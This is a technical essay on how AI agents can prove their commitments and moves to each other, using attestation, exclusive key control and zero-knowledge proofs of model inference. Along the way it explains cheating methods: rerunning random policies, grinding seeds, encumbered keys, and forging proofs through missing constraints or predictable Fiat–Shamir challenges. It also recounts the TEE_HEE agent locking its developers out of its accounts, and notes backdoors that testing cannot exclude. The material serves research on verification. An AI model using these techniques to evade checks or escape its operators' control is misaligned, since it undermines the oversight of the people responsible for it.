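A shared ledger can ensure that the attested program has only one history, but it doesn't stop Bob from running a defector on another machine.

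### Running a random policy again

A policy that makes random choices gives Bob another loophole. Some of the equilibria described earlier need such policies, and language models usually choose their words partly at random.

Suppose Alice always cooperates and Bob attests a policy that cooperates nine times out of ten. On average, she expects 2.7 and he expects 3.1. Bob runs the policy, discards the answer if it is "cooperate", and runs it again. If a policy defects with probability p, the number of runs before the first defection averages 1/p, so he needs ten runs on average. After n runs, he has seen at least one defection with probability

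1 − 0.9^n

which is 65 per cent for 10 runs and 90 per cent for 22. He then sends Alice the signed "defect" with a genuine report. He earns 4 and she earns 0, and nothing she receives mentions the discarded answers. Even if each attested answer took 43 seconds, as in the test of PAL*M described earlier, ten runs would take only about seven minutes.

Alice's nonce doesn't prevent this, because Bob can use the same nonce in every run. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which proposes checks on a language model's random choices, has to assume that the operator can't influence the random seed and that outsiders can audit a limited number of retries.

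The program could instead compute its random numbers from its input, so that running it again gives the same answer. But Bob may control part of the input. If he fills in a reference number, he can try different numbers until one produces "defect". *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) describes this as a grinding attack.

Committing to the input first does not help if the commitment determines the random numbers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a dishonest party can make a commitment, see the resulting numbers, and start again with another. It proposes that an authenticated service record exactly one commitment per session before anyone can know the random challenge.

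Alice and Bob can do this themselves with a version of Blum's coin toss:

1. Bob sends Alice a commitment to his policy, the rest of its input and a random number r_B.
2. Alice accepts only one commitment for this game, then sends her own random number r_A.
3. Bob's attested program checks the commitment, computes seed = Hash(r_A || r_B), and uses it for every random choice.
4. Alice receives the move along with a signed statement that covers the commitment and r_A.

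Neither player can steer the seed if the other chooses at random. Restarting or cloning the program now produces the same move, provided the computation is exactly repeatable. Bob can still withhold a move he dislikes, so Alice's program should treat silence as defection and refuse to restart the game.

If many people need to trust the draw, they can use a public source of randomness. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) has the data's owner register a commitment with several independent servers. A later value from a randomness beacon, which many parties produce jointly, then decides the sample. Because of network delays, servers may assign the same commitment to different rounds of the beacon, and so to different random samples.

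### Binding the power to act

Bob's other copies are harmless if they can't do anything that matters to Alice. So she needs to know that the program she has checked is the only one that can make his move.

Wei Dai proposed a way to arrange this that he called "secure joint construction". Two AI systems bargain over a joint decision procedure. They then build a new machine to carry it out, each watching the other to make sure that the machine follows the agreed procedure. Both then transfer all their resources to it and shut down. Neither has to prove what its own source code was, because the old programs no longer control anything.

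Another participant asked for a model precise enough to program, and Dai described a small game:

1. Each player sends a text to a trusted construction service.
2. The service builds one machine for each distinct text and uses the text as the machine's program.
3. Each player may transfer its resources to a machine, which then makes all of that player's moves.
4. The machines, and any players who kept their resources, play the original game.

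In equilibrium, Alice and Bob both submit a program that cooperates if everyone has transferred their resources to it and defects otherwise. Both transfer their resources, and each earns 3. If Bob keeps his resources or transfers them to a different machine, the machine acting for Alice defects and he earns at most 1. Any copies he keeps of his old program don't affect the outcome, because they can't make a move in the game.

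Because one machine makes both moves, the design also prevents Bob from collecting Alice's payment and then unplugging the machine before it pays her.

Dai's model assumes that the construction service exists. An attested enclave that both players fund could provide it, subject to the hardware risks described earlier. The model also assumes that players can hand over their resources completely. Bob can hand over his money, but he keeps his knowledge and his ability to start again with new money.

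*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes a one-sided version. A smart contract holds an agent's funds and accepts a transaction only if it comes with an attestation or a signature from an approved enclave key, so a second copy running elsewhere could not spend the money. But if Bob can edit the list of approved keys, he can add his defector's key, so Alice has to check who controls the list.

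### An agent with its own accounts

In October 2024, developers from Nous Research and the Teleport and Flashbots projects tried to give an AI agent, TEE_HEE, sole control of an X account. They wanted to prove that no person was writing the posts. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates the launch to 29 October. The agent ran under Intel TDX and posted every 30 minutes.

It was easy to give TEE_HEE sole control of a cryptocurrency wallet, because the program generated the private key inside the TEE and never released it. The X account already existed and its developers knew the password, so the program had to lock them out:

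1. The developers gave the program the password to an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program checked that no recovery option was set, then changed the password to one it had generated.
2. It logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the account to the email address it now controlled.
3. It removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other sessions.
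4. It created an access token for posting and obtained an attestation report containing the account's name.

Without the third step, a developer could have kept posting from a phone that was still logged in. Anyone could check the published source code against the measurement and confirm that the program would request a report naming the account only after taking over the account.

The agent's control was exclusive only within limits. The developers programmed it to print its passwords in a log after seven days so that they could recover the account. They could also stop it at any time by unplugging its only machine. The language model ran elsewhere, and the developers trusted an outside service, OpenRouter, to return the model's real answers. A dishonest service could have written the posts without knowing any password.

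X and Cock.li were also outside the arrangement. A company that hosts accounts can normally suspend them or reset their passwords, and a measurement of TEE_HEE's code is not evidence of what the companies' staff will do.

With a seven-day release, Alice would be safe in a game that ended on the third day if the program had a reliable clock. Support for trusted time varies between TEEs, and if a program takes the time from its host, the owner can trigger the release early by changing the host's clock.

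*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay their costs, and create successors. The paper notes that people deploy such agents mainly to earn money, and that the principal keeps the owner keys and sets the objective. Sealing an agent's signing key does not bind a principal whose owner key can override it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) adds that today's agents typically depend on a human operator for computing power, so the operator can stop them by withdrawing it.

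### Keys locked in somebody else's enclave

A TEE can also hide restrictions on a key. Suppose Bob offers to pay Alice and proves that he can sign with an account's key. The key might be inside a TEE that lets him sign anything except a payment to her, perhaps because a rival has paid him to accept that rule. An ordinary proof that he knows the key would still succeed, because the TEE would help him produce it.

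Kelkar, Babel and colleagues (2023), in *Complete Knowledge*, call such a key encumbered. In their main example, vote-selling, a voter locks her voting key in a TEE that can sign a ballot only for one candidate, then sells proof of this to a briber. She can still use the same key for everything else, so she gives up little by selling.

Their remedy is a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that the prover can use a key without restriction. In one version, the prover puts the key into a TEE program that reveals it to her on request, and the TEE attests that it does so. Any earlier restriction is then useless, because she could read the key. This version would fail if someone could practically run one TEE inside another or forge an attestation.

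The second version uses the specialised chips used to mine cryptocurrency. The prover must solve a puzzle faster than ordinary computers can, and solving it reveals the key with high probability. The chips accept only unencrypted input, so the prover can read what goes in. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) recommends such proofs for organisations that vote on a blockchain, where encumbered keys make bribery easier.

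Alice needs Bob's attested program to hold a key that Bob can't read. A proof of complete knowledge would show her the opposite, that Bob knows the key himself and is free to pay or refuse. Once he has known a key, he can't prove that he has forgotten it, so he has to move the money to a new account whose key the program generated.

A key is also weak evidence of who is behind it. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a wallet that keeps keys in TEEs so that several people can share or rent the same account, which undermines the usual assumption that one person or organisation controls each key. Someone using a key today may therefore not be the person who built up its long record of kept promises.

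### What one program can control alone

The table shows how far Bob could give an attested program exclusive control over different things.

| What Bob hands over | Can one program control it alone? | Who could still interfere |
|---|---|---|
| A new blockchain key generated in the TEE | Yes, while the hardware is secure | Anyone who can switch off the machine |
| Money in escrow | Yes, up to the amount deposited | Whoever runs the escrow |
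| An email or social-media account | Only if the platform leaves it alone | The platform's staff |
| A bank account | Only if the bank agrees to take orders from nobody else | The bank and the courts |
| A firm's general conduct | No | Its managers, staff, subsidiaries and other programs |

In the running game, exclusive control is possible because cooperating means making one payment from one account. If the matching program holds the account's only key, Bob can run any number of defecting programs without affecting Alice, though he can still prevent the payment by switching the machine off.

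No single key controls whether a firm keeps a promise about its conduct, such as the earlier promise not to undercut Alice's prices. Bob's firm could break that promise through a salesperson, a second website or a new company with a different name. Bob could put down a deposit that he would lose if he undercut Alice, but she would need a reliable way to detect undercutting, and the deposit would deter him only if it exceeded what he stood to gain.

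## How can an agent prove that a move came from a hidden policy?

A zero-knowledge proof lets Bob prove to Alice that his move came from his policy, while keeping the policy secret and running it on any machine. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that such a guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions rather than on trust in the chip's vendor.

Bob may want to keep his policy secret for several reasons. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) mentions privacy and commercial value. Secrecy may also protect him strategically, because someone who knows how much bad behaviour his policy tolerates can misbehave up to that limit.

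### The statement Bob proves

Bob first publishes a commitment C to his policy's weights w, using a random value r. Later the policy receives an observation x and returns a move a. Bob then proves that he knows w and r such that

C = Com(w; r) and a = f_w(x)

where f_w is the policy with weights w. Alice knows C, x, a and the general form of f, but not w or r. When Alice and Bob committed to programs earlier, nothing connected Bob's move to the committed text. The second equation supplies that connection. Cryptographers call this method commit-and-prove.

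Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, define the three properties that such a proof needs:

- **Completeness:** If the statement is true and Bob follows the procedure, Alice accepts.
- **Soundness:** If the statement is false, Bob cannot feasibly produce a proof that Alice accepts.
- **Zero knowledge:** The proof reveals nothing about w and r except that the statement is true.

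Formally, a proof is zero knowledge if a fast program that isn't given w could produce messages that look just like Bob's. Alice could then run that program herself, so she learns nothing about w from Bob's messages.

### A policy with two weights

Suppose Alice has played other strangers before, and a public record lists her moves. Bob's policy receives x₁, the number of times she cooperated, and x₂, the number of times she defected. It cooperates if

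w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0

Bob's weights are 2 and −3, so Alice needs more than 1.5 cooperations for each defection.

Bob commits to the weights with a toy version of Pedersen's scheme:

C = 2^w₁ × 3^w₂ × 4^r (mod 23)

"Mod 23" means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. A negative power is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by the positive power, so 3^(−3) is 6, because 3^3 = 27 and 27 × 6 = 162 = 7 × 23 + 1. Bob picks r = 5. The three factors are then 4, 6 and 12. Their product is 288, and he publishes its remainder, C = 12.

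The weights −1 and −1 with r = 4 also give 12. Those weights belong to a policy that never cooperates, since neither count in the record can be negative. For every pair of weights, some r produces 12, so Pedersen's scheme hides the weights perfectly. With numbers this small, Bob could find the second r by trial and switch policies, but the groups in real systems are far too large for this search.

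For the same reason, the proof has to show that Bob knows suitable weights, not merely that they exist. There are always weights that open C and lead to "defect", and others that open C and lead to "cooperate". Cryptographers define "knows" to mean that anyone who could rerun Bob's proving program at will could extract w and r from it.

### The computation as equations

Alice's record is 4 cooperations and 2 defections, so the weighted sum is 8 − 6 = 2 and Bob's policy cooperates. Let a be 1 if Bob reports "cooperate" and 0 if he reports "defect". Proof systems work with equations, so Bob has to rewrite the test "is the sum positive?" in that form:

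1. 2^w₁ × 3^w₂ × 4^r = 12 (mod 23)
2. s = 4w₁ + 2w₂
3. t = a(s − 1) − (1 − a)s
4. t = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃
5. b(b − 1) = 0 for each of the four b's

Equation 3 sets t to s − 1 if Bob reports cooperation and to −s if he reports defection. Since s is a whole number, t is nonnegative exactly when the report is correct. Equations 4 and 5 check this by writing t in binary, which works only for numbers from 0 to 15.

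| What Bob tries | s | t | Which equation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 2 and −3, reports "cooperate" | 2 | 1 | None |
| Uses 2 and −3, reports "defect" | 2 | −2 | Equation 4, because no four bits give −2 |
| Switches to −1 and −1 but keeps r = 5, reports "defect" | −6 | 6 | Equation 1, because the left side is 2 |

Real systems do all this arithmetic modulo a large prime. There, −2 becomes an enormous positive number, which doesn't fit in four bits either.

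### Convincing Alice without showing the weights

Bob could prove the five equations by sending Alice w₁, w₂ and r, but she would then know his policy. A short exchange proves the first equation without revealing them:

1. Bob picks three random masks, 7, 1 and 6, and sends T = 2^7 × 3^1 × 4^6 = 9 (mod 23).
2. Alice sends a random challenge, 3.
3. Bob multiplies each secret by 3 and adds its mask. The powers repeat after 11 steps, so he reduces the results modulo 11 and sends 2, 3 and 10.
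4. Alice checks that 2^2 × 3^3 × 4^10 equals T × C^3. Both sides are 4.

The masks make Bob's replies look random. If he could answer two different challenges for the same T, subtracting one set of replies from the other would reveal his weights, so someone who can answer most challenges must know them. Alice could fake the exchange alone by choosing the challenge and replies first, then calculating a T that fits. The exchange is therefore zero-knowledge, as long as she picks her challenge at random.

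Bob proves the other equations with similar exchanges. To prove that b is 0 or 1, for example, he shows that he knows one of two secrets without revealing which one. He can replace Alice's challenge with a hash of the messages so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The proof then becomes a single message that anyone can check.

### From two weights to a neural network

A neural network repeatedly multiplies numbers by weights and adds them up, as Bob's tiny policy does, then applies non-linear functions to the results. Proving these steps requires four additions to the method.

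Proofs use whole numbers, so Zhong and colleagues convert the network's fractions to fixed-point numbers by multiplying each one by a scaling factor and rounding the result. With a factor of 100, 0.37 × 1.20 becomes 37 × 120 = 4,440, which is at a scale of 10,000. Dividing by 100 to restore the original scale and rounding down gives 44, which represents 0.44. The proof has to cover this rounding too. Because rounding can change a close decision, Bob must commit to the whole-number version of his network and use that version to play.

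**Sum-check.** Each entry in a product of two matrices is a long sum of products. The sum-check protocol lets Alice verify such a sum without adding it up. Bob's weighted sum, 2 × 4 + (−3) × 2, is a small example. Bob treats his weights as the values of a straight line at X = 0 and X = 1, which gives 2 − 5X. Alice's record likewise gives 4 − 2X. The product of the two lines is

g(X) = 8 − 24X + 10X²

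Bob claims that the sum is 2 and sends g. Alice checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 − 6 = 2, then picks a random number, say 7, and computes g(7) = 330. She calculates for herself that the record's line is −10 at 7. Bob opens his commitment at that one point to show that the weights' line is −33 there. The product, −10 × −33 = 330, matches g(7).

To claim a sum of 0, which would justify defecting, Bob would need a different g. He might send 7 − 24X + 10X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0. At 7 it gives 329, and Alice rejects it. Two different quadratic curves meet in at most two points, so if she picks from trillions of numbers, he will almost certainly fail.

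The protocol saves no work with two terms, but a sum of 2^n terms takes only n rounds. A million terms therefore take about 20 rounds, and Bob still opens the commitment at only one point.

In the simple form above, each opening gives Alice an equation about the weights, here 7w₂ − 6w₁ = −33. A second equation would let her solve for both weights. A zero-knowledge version also hides these values. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving the output of language models, omits this step. That is harmless if the weights are already public, but secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

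**Lookup tables.** *Jolt Atlas* (2026) explains that non-linear functions can take so many equations that they become the main cost of a proof. A cheaper method is to publish a table of every permitted input with its correct output, then prove that each pair the network used is in the table. One common way to prove this compares two sums at a random number α:

Σ 1/(α − aᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ)

The aᵢ are the values used, the tⱼ are the table's entries, and mⱼ is the number of times entry j was used. If the network used 1, 1 and 3 from a table of 0 to 3, both sides are 2/(α − 1) + 1/(α − 3). A value missing from the table adds a term on the left with no match on the right, so the two sides differ except for a very unlikely choice of α. If the table holds pairs, each pair is first combined into one number. A table of the numbers 0 to 15 could also replace the four bits in Bob's test.

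*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) lists three things to prove about each matrix product. Its input must be the output of the previous step, the multiplication must be correct, and the weights must match the committed model. Without the last check, Bob could commit to one network and prove a correct computation by another. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) ties the weights to the commitment by hashing them inside the proof and publishing the hash, so Alice can compare it with the one she already has. This can take more computation than proving the network's own arithmetic, and Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) designed a method that takes less in *Artemis*.

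Usually only the network's weights are secret. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), for instance, the network's layers and connections are public. As with attestation, the commitment also has to cover any private prompt.

### Who supplies the observation

For a policy that makes no random choices, Bob can prove only one move for a given commitment and observation. But if he can choose the observation, he can choose the move. If he claims that Alice cooperated 3 times when she actually cooperated 4 times, the weighted sum becomes 6 − 6 = 0, his policy defects, and his proof is still valid.

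Alice should therefore supply the observation or check it against a source she trusts. The observation should also include her nonce and both players' names, like the signed moves described earlier. If it contains Bob's private data, such as a bank balance, the bank can sign the data and Bob can prove in zero knowledge that the signature is valid. Alice then relies on the bank to report the balance correctly.

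### Random choices that neither side controls

Some policies cooperate only part of the time. Blum's coin toss, described earlier, would supply random numbers that neither player controls, but both players would see them. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, give a method that keeps both the final random number and the probability hidden. Suppose Bob's policy cooperates with a secret probability of 11/16:

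1. Bob picks a random number from 0 to 15, say 6, which is 0110 in binary. For each bit he sends two commitments, one to the bit and one to its opposite, and proves that they are opposites.
2. Alice picks her own random number, say 12, or 1100, and sends it.
3. Wherever Alice's bit is 1, they swap Bob's two commitments. The first commitment in each pair now holds a bit of 1010, or 10, which Alice can't read.
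4. Bob's policy cooperates if this number is below 11. Bob announces the move and proves that he made the comparison correctly.

If Alice had picked 13, the hidden number would have been 11 and Bob's policy would have defected. Either way, Alice learns only the move.

Shared randomness also matters in program equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues proved that programs that simulate each other can reach every payoff in Tennenholtz's folk theorem if they share a source of randomness, but can't reach all of them without it.

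### When the hidden policy always defects

Bob can commit to the weights −1 and −1, defect, and honestly prove that the move came from the committed policy. Alice then knows where his move came from, but she had no reason to expect anything better than defection.

Duclaux and colleagues proved a general result that explains why. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but plays any move the first player chooses, then the pure equilibria between programs lead to the same moves as the pure equilibria of the original game. A commitment that perfectly hides its contents looks the same whatever the policy does. In the running game, a commitment with proof of the move's origin therefore leaves mutual defection as the only pure equilibrium outcome.

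To change this, Bob has to reveal something about how his policy behaves, which he can do without revealing the weights. His policy cooperates with everyone who has cooperated at least once and never defected if and only if w₁ is positive. He can prove that w₁ is positive by using the same binary test as before to show that w₁ − 1 is zero or more. This single proof covers infinitely many records and rules out the policy that always defects.

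### Mechanisms that nobody else sees

Canetti and colleagues developed this idea for mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies the rules of auctions and similar procedures. Their paper was originally titled *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*. A seller normally commits to rules by announcing them, but the announcement can reveal secrets such as the seller's costs. The seller can instead confide in a mediator, as Goethe did when he sold a poem. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and asked the publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that much.

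In Canetti and colleagues' protocol, the seller publishes a commitment to the rules and a zero-knowledge proof that the rules have certain properties. Two common properties are that honest buyers never lose by taking part and that nobody gains by misreporting what the item is worth to them. The buyers then report their values, and the seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the committed rules.

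In one example, the seller hides two prices. The buyer can pay s₁ for a 50 per cent chance of getting the item, and a further s₂ to make it certain. The buyer gets nothing if half their reported value is below s₁, and gets the item for certain if half their reported value is at least as high as both prices. If s₁ is 6 and s₂ is 2, a buyer who values the item at 10 gets nothing by telling the truth, but can buy it for 8 by claiming to value it at 12. Honesty is always best if and only if s₁ is no higher than s₂. The seller can prove that this condition holds without revealing either price, by comparing the committed prices bit by bit.

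The main theorem extends this to any mechanism and any property that has a formal proof of reasonable length. It relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and a public random string. Even if the seller never had definite rules in mind, messages that pass the checks will, except with a tiny probability, have committed the seller to some set of rules with the promised properties before the buyers reported anything.

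The property has to be precise enough to prove. Canetti and colleagues say that their method can't check whether rules follow the spirit of a law, not just its letter. The method also doesn't help a buyer choose between two sellers with hidden rules, since both may prove that honesty is in the buyer's interest while one charges far more.

### Hidden policies in the running game

Proving that w₁ is positive shows that Bob's policy will cooperate with a stranger who has a clean record. If Alice has such a record, his policy will cooperate whatever she does now, and she earns 4 by defecting, so her position is like the one at the start. She needs to know that his cooperation depends on hers.

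Suppose each policy also receives a bit v, which is 1 if the other player has proved property P about its own committed policy. P has two parts:

- If v = 1, the policy cooperates.
- If v = 0, the policy cooperates with a probability of at most 2/3, whatever else it observes.

If both players prove P, both policies cooperate and each player earns 3. Suppose Bob commits to some other policy. He cannot prove P, so Alice's policy receives v = 0 and cooperates with some probability q. Bob's best response is to defect, which earns him

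4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q

This is at most 3 if q is at most 2/3, so he gains nothing. Bob can keep his q secret too, along with any dependence on the other player's record. P refers to v, not to anyone's commitment, so it avoids the circular hashes that arose when programs had to contain each other's measurements.

Each player needs two proofs. The proof of P comes with the commitment, before anyone moves, and shows what the hidden policy will do. The proof of origin comes with the move and shows that the committed policy produced it. Without the second proof, Bob could prove P, then ignore the policy and defect.

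Alice can tell that Bob defected if his proof is missing, but that doesn't undo his move. Canetti and colleagues assume that someone can punish a seller who breaks the rules. Alice and Bob play only once, so they need an arrangement, such as an escrow account, under which a move counts only if it comes with a valid proof.

### Proving properties of a network

Proving a property of a large network is much harder than proving that one weight is positive. Zhong and colleagues' system, PANDA, proves that a hidden network gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a chosen input.

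For example, Bob's tiny policy cooperates for every record with 4 to 6 cooperations and 0 to 2 defections, because the sum is always positive. The first weight is positive and the second negative, so the sum is lowest with the fewest cooperations and the most defections, where it is 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2.

PANDA does something similar for a network by enclosing each non-linear function between two straight lines to calculate limits on the output. Finding good lines is slow, but Bob can do it outside the proof. The proof only has to show that his lines enclose the function and that the limits follow from them.

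Such a proof rules out any backdoor that changes the answer within the range it covers, however rare the trigger, which testing can't do. But the range may be small, and the straight lines can be too loose to prove a property that is true. The largest networks in Zhong and colleagues' tests had about 2.9 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical language model. It is also unclear what "a small distance" should mean for a written prompt, where adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

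### A record proved against the same commitment

Bob can also show how his hidden policy has behaved. Suppose he published C some time ago and has since proved two moves against it. The policy cooperated with a player whose record was 4 cooperations and 2 defections, and defected against one with 3 and 2. Alice can write these moves as inequalities:

4w₁ + 2w₂ > 0

3w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ 0

Subtracting the second inequality from the first shows that w₁ is positive. Together with the first inequality, this implies that the policy cooperates with anyone who has at least two cooperations for every defection. Two past moves thus give Alice a guarantee about games Bob has never played. An ordinary reputation would not give her this guarantee, because Bob could change his policy after earning it.

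She can also infer from the same inequalities that his break-even point lies between 1.5 and 2 cooperations per defection. She gradually learns the secret from his moves, even though the proofs reveal nothing beyond their statements.

Alice's deduction works because she knows the policy has only two weights and a simple form. A neural network could cooperate in a thousand recorded games and defect in the next. Its record has the same limits as the tests discussed earlier, so Alice would want her game to look just like the recorded ones.

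Bob could also play against his own accounts, leave out the games where his policy defected, or keep ten commitments and show her only the one with the best record. A public log that allows one commitment per player and numbers each player's games would prevent the last two, but it would not show who his opponents were.

### Compared with reading the code

In program equilibrium, each program receives the other's source code and has to work out what the other will do. That can be difficult even for short programs. Critch and colleagues' conjecture about DUPOC and CUPOD, mentioned earlier, had no proof until November 2026, when Duclaux and colleagues proved it for one system of logic.

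With a hidden policy, Bob finds the proof of P. He knows his own weights and can design the policy to make P easy to prove. Alice only has to check the result, whereas a program like DUPOC has to find the proof itself. Differences in spacing or programming language don't matter, because P concerns what the policy does, not how Bob wrote it.

Alice and Bob have to agree beforehand on P, the property that Bob will prove about his policy. A program that reads source code can respond to anything it finds there, including a trick that its own author never thought of, but Alice learns only whether P is true. If P doesn't specify what Bob's policy does when a message arrives late, for example, she can't look it up, and he may have chosen a policy that defects in that case.

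## What do such proofs cost for real models, and how do they fail?

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that handles Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. *Sable*, from the same month, proves runs of smaller models on longer texts.

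The table gives proving times on one GPU and checking times on one CPU core. The token counts include the prompt. "Active" parameters are those a model uses to process a single token.

| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | Under 0.2 MB | – |
| FlashProve, one request | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (17 billion active) | 1,024 | H100 | 59 s | 19 MB | 21 s |
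| FlashProve, 24 requests | Same | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 19 MB each | 21 s each |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 93 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 362 MB | 40 s |
| *Sable* | Qwen3, 30 billion (3 billion active) | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 85 s | 111 MB | 20 s |

FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). *Sable* takes 41 to 50 times as long as simply running Qwen2.5 in its own software, and about 90 times as long as running it in a faster commercial-style set-up. By contrast, attesting a session with PAL*M added about 13 per cent.

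A proof for a single move is affordable. At public rental prices, a *Sable* proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384. If the payoffs in the running game are in dollars, cooperation earns each player $2 more than mutual defection, so the proof costs little by comparison. The cost would be harder to justify for an agent that makes thousands of small deals a day.

Bob does most of the computation. He has to commit to the network's intermediate values and prove every rounding step, which takes about 720 billion table lookups for 16,384 tokens. One long text takes longer to prove than several short ones of the same total length, because a language model compares each token with all the earlier ones. *Sable* reports 398 seconds for one text of 16,384 tokens and 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096. FlashProve is much faster when it handles requests together. Razzaq (2026),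 in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 17 tokens a second for one request and 111 for a batch of 24. Alice and Bob have only one game to prove, so they would not benefit from batching.

Other published results are for smaller models. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported a proof for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in about 22 seconds on a CPU, and speedups of 279 and 185 times over two systems from 2024. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. DeepProve's own system proves every generated token, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and Alice can check the result in 1 to 3.7 seconds. The GPU times for GPT-2 in *NanoZK* (2026) are only projections from CPU measurements on much smaller networks.

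### What the proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. That is enough if Bob's policy outputs a single token for "cooperate" or "defect". If the policy generates reasoning before its move, Alice also needs to know that the reasoning came from the committed model. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

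FlashProve doesn't check random choices or where a reply should end. If Bob's agent writes "I will pay 3 if you pay first", Bob can cut the reply after "3" and still have a valid proof. *Sable* checks the whole reply, including its ending and any random choices, but doesn't hide the weights.

### The model that was proved and the model that played

Proof systems work with whole numbers, but companies usually run models with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. Because of rounding, the order of addition can change the result. Suppose Bob's policy cooperates if the sum of 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 is positive. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so a machine that adds from left to right gets 0 and defects, while one that adds the two large numbers first gets 1 and cooperates. The order can depend on the GPU's software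 and on how many requests the GPU is handling at once.

*Sable* avoids this by defining a whole-number version of the model with every rounding step fixed. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, its version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions in two sets of text. Many of these differences are probably between tokens that the model gives almost equal probability, since *Sable*'s versions of two Qwen3 models scored within two points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. However, one changed token can still alter all the text generated after it.

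Bob therefore has to play with the whole-number version, and any tests that Alice relies on must use it too. An auditor who saw the original cooperate in 500 games has tested a slightly different policy from the one Bob plays.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead tries to prove replies from unmodified commercial software, which presumably means accepting small numerical deviations. In calibration tests on five models, the system wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic, and it passed all 14 cases in a test of cheating. But proving a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and Song has not yet proved that this version is zero-knowledge.

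### Missing equations

A proof can be cryptographically perfect and still prove the wrong statement. In the earlier example, Bob's weights of 2 and −3 told him to cooperate. He couldn't report "defect" because that required writing t = −2 in binary as

t = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃

where another equation forced each b to be 0 or 1. If the programmer forgets that equation, Bob sets b₀ to −2 and the others to 0. Every remaining equation holds, and Alice accepts a proof that his policy defected.

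The programmer can also allow too many bits. Suppose the system does this arithmetic modulo 23, where −2 is the same as 21. Four bits can't represent 21, but five can (10101), so if the programmer allows five bits, Bob's false report passes again.

Real systems use much larger moduli, but neural networks also produce much larger numbers. *Sable* works modulo a prime of about 2 billion, and one step in a language model can produce numbers up to about half that size. The paper therefore proves limits on every quantity, which ensures that any equation that holds modulo the prime also holds for ordinary whole numbers.

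The lookup tables need similar care. The check described earlier adds 1/(α − a) for each value a that the network uses. If p is the prime and Bob uses a false value a exactly p times, its terms add up to p/(α − a), which is 0 modulo p, so the false value disappears from the check. With 720 billion lookups, he could repeat a value that many times, so *Sable* splits the lookups into groups of at most about 1 billion.

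Computer-checked proofs can catch many of these mistakes, but only in the version of the system they describe. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol sound in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. Pogorelec notes that the developers don't promise that their paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Nobody has formally checked the program FlashProve uses to produce its proofs. A bug there can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, so the main danger is that Bob's weights might leak.

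### Predicting the challenge

In the sum-check example, Bob had to send a curve before Alice picked the number 7. If he had known her choice, he could have claimed a sum of 0 and sent

g(X) = −6 + 6X + 6X²

Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, and its value at 7 is 330, as Alice expects. She would then have accepted a false proof that his policy defects.

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces Alice's choice of challenge with a hash of Bob's messages. Bob can compute the hash himself, but if he changes the curve to suit the challenge, the challenge changes too. As with hash commitments, the usual security proof treats the hash as a perfectly random function, and until 2025 researchers had seen this assumption fail only in contrived schemes.

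*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on GKR, a standard protocol that uses sum-checks to verify a computation layer by layer. In the attack, the program being proved computes the hash function that generates the challenge, so it can work out the challenge in advance and choose values that make a false claim pass at that one point. The paper also shows how to rewrite any program so that it behaves exactly as before but has a valid-looking proof for whatever output the attacker wants.

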